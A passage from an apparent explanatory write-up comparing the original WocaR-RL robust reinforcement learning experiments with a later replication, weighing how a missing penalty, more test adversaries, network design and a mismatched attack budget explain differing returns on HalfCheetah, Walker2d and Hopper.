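The missing penalty is the best-supported explanation. Restoring it raised the returns above the original figures on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but closed only about a third of the gap on Hopper. The penalty may not be the whole explanation on the other two robots either. Liang and colleagues found that agents they trained without it still did better than SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA agents, and concluded that most of the robustness came from the worst-attack critic.

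The two sets of experiments differed in other ways too:

| | Liang and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | One recurrent layer | Two ordinary layers |
| Learned adversaries per agent | 230 | 2,328 |
| Episodes per attacker | 50 | 1,000 |
| Agent reported | A middling one out of 30 | The best from a search over settings |
| Budget for the critic's action ranges | 0.01 in the code | Rises to the full 0.05 to 0.15 |

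The larger number of attackers must account for some of the drop, since adding attackers can only lower an agent's minimum. But more attackers cannot explain why other methods improved. On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg's lowest return rose from 2,512 in Liang and colleagues' tests to 3,796 in the new ones, and Radial's rose from 2,674 to 4,028. Differences in code, tuning or simulator version evidently changed some results by more than 1,000. The recurrent network may also have helped the original agents, because a policy with memory can compare each observation with earlier ones.

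The budget in the last row of the table may matter most for the critic. According to Andam and colleagues, the original code used a budget of 0.01 on every robot to compute the range of actions an adversary could cause, although the attacks in the tests used 0.05 to 0.15. The original critic therefore learned the worst case for a much weaker adversary, and its values were not reliable lower bounds for the budgets in the tests. Andam and colleagues used the full budget, which loosens the output bounds. A critic trained on the resulting wide ranges may rate nearly every action as disastrous and give the policy little guidance. The penalty narrows the ranges, which could be why it helped WocaR-RL so much.

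Training the new version with the old budget of 0.01 would test this explanation. Running the 2,328 attackers against the original agents would show how much of the drop comes from the harsher test, but those agents run only with their own code and an outdated version of MuJoCo.
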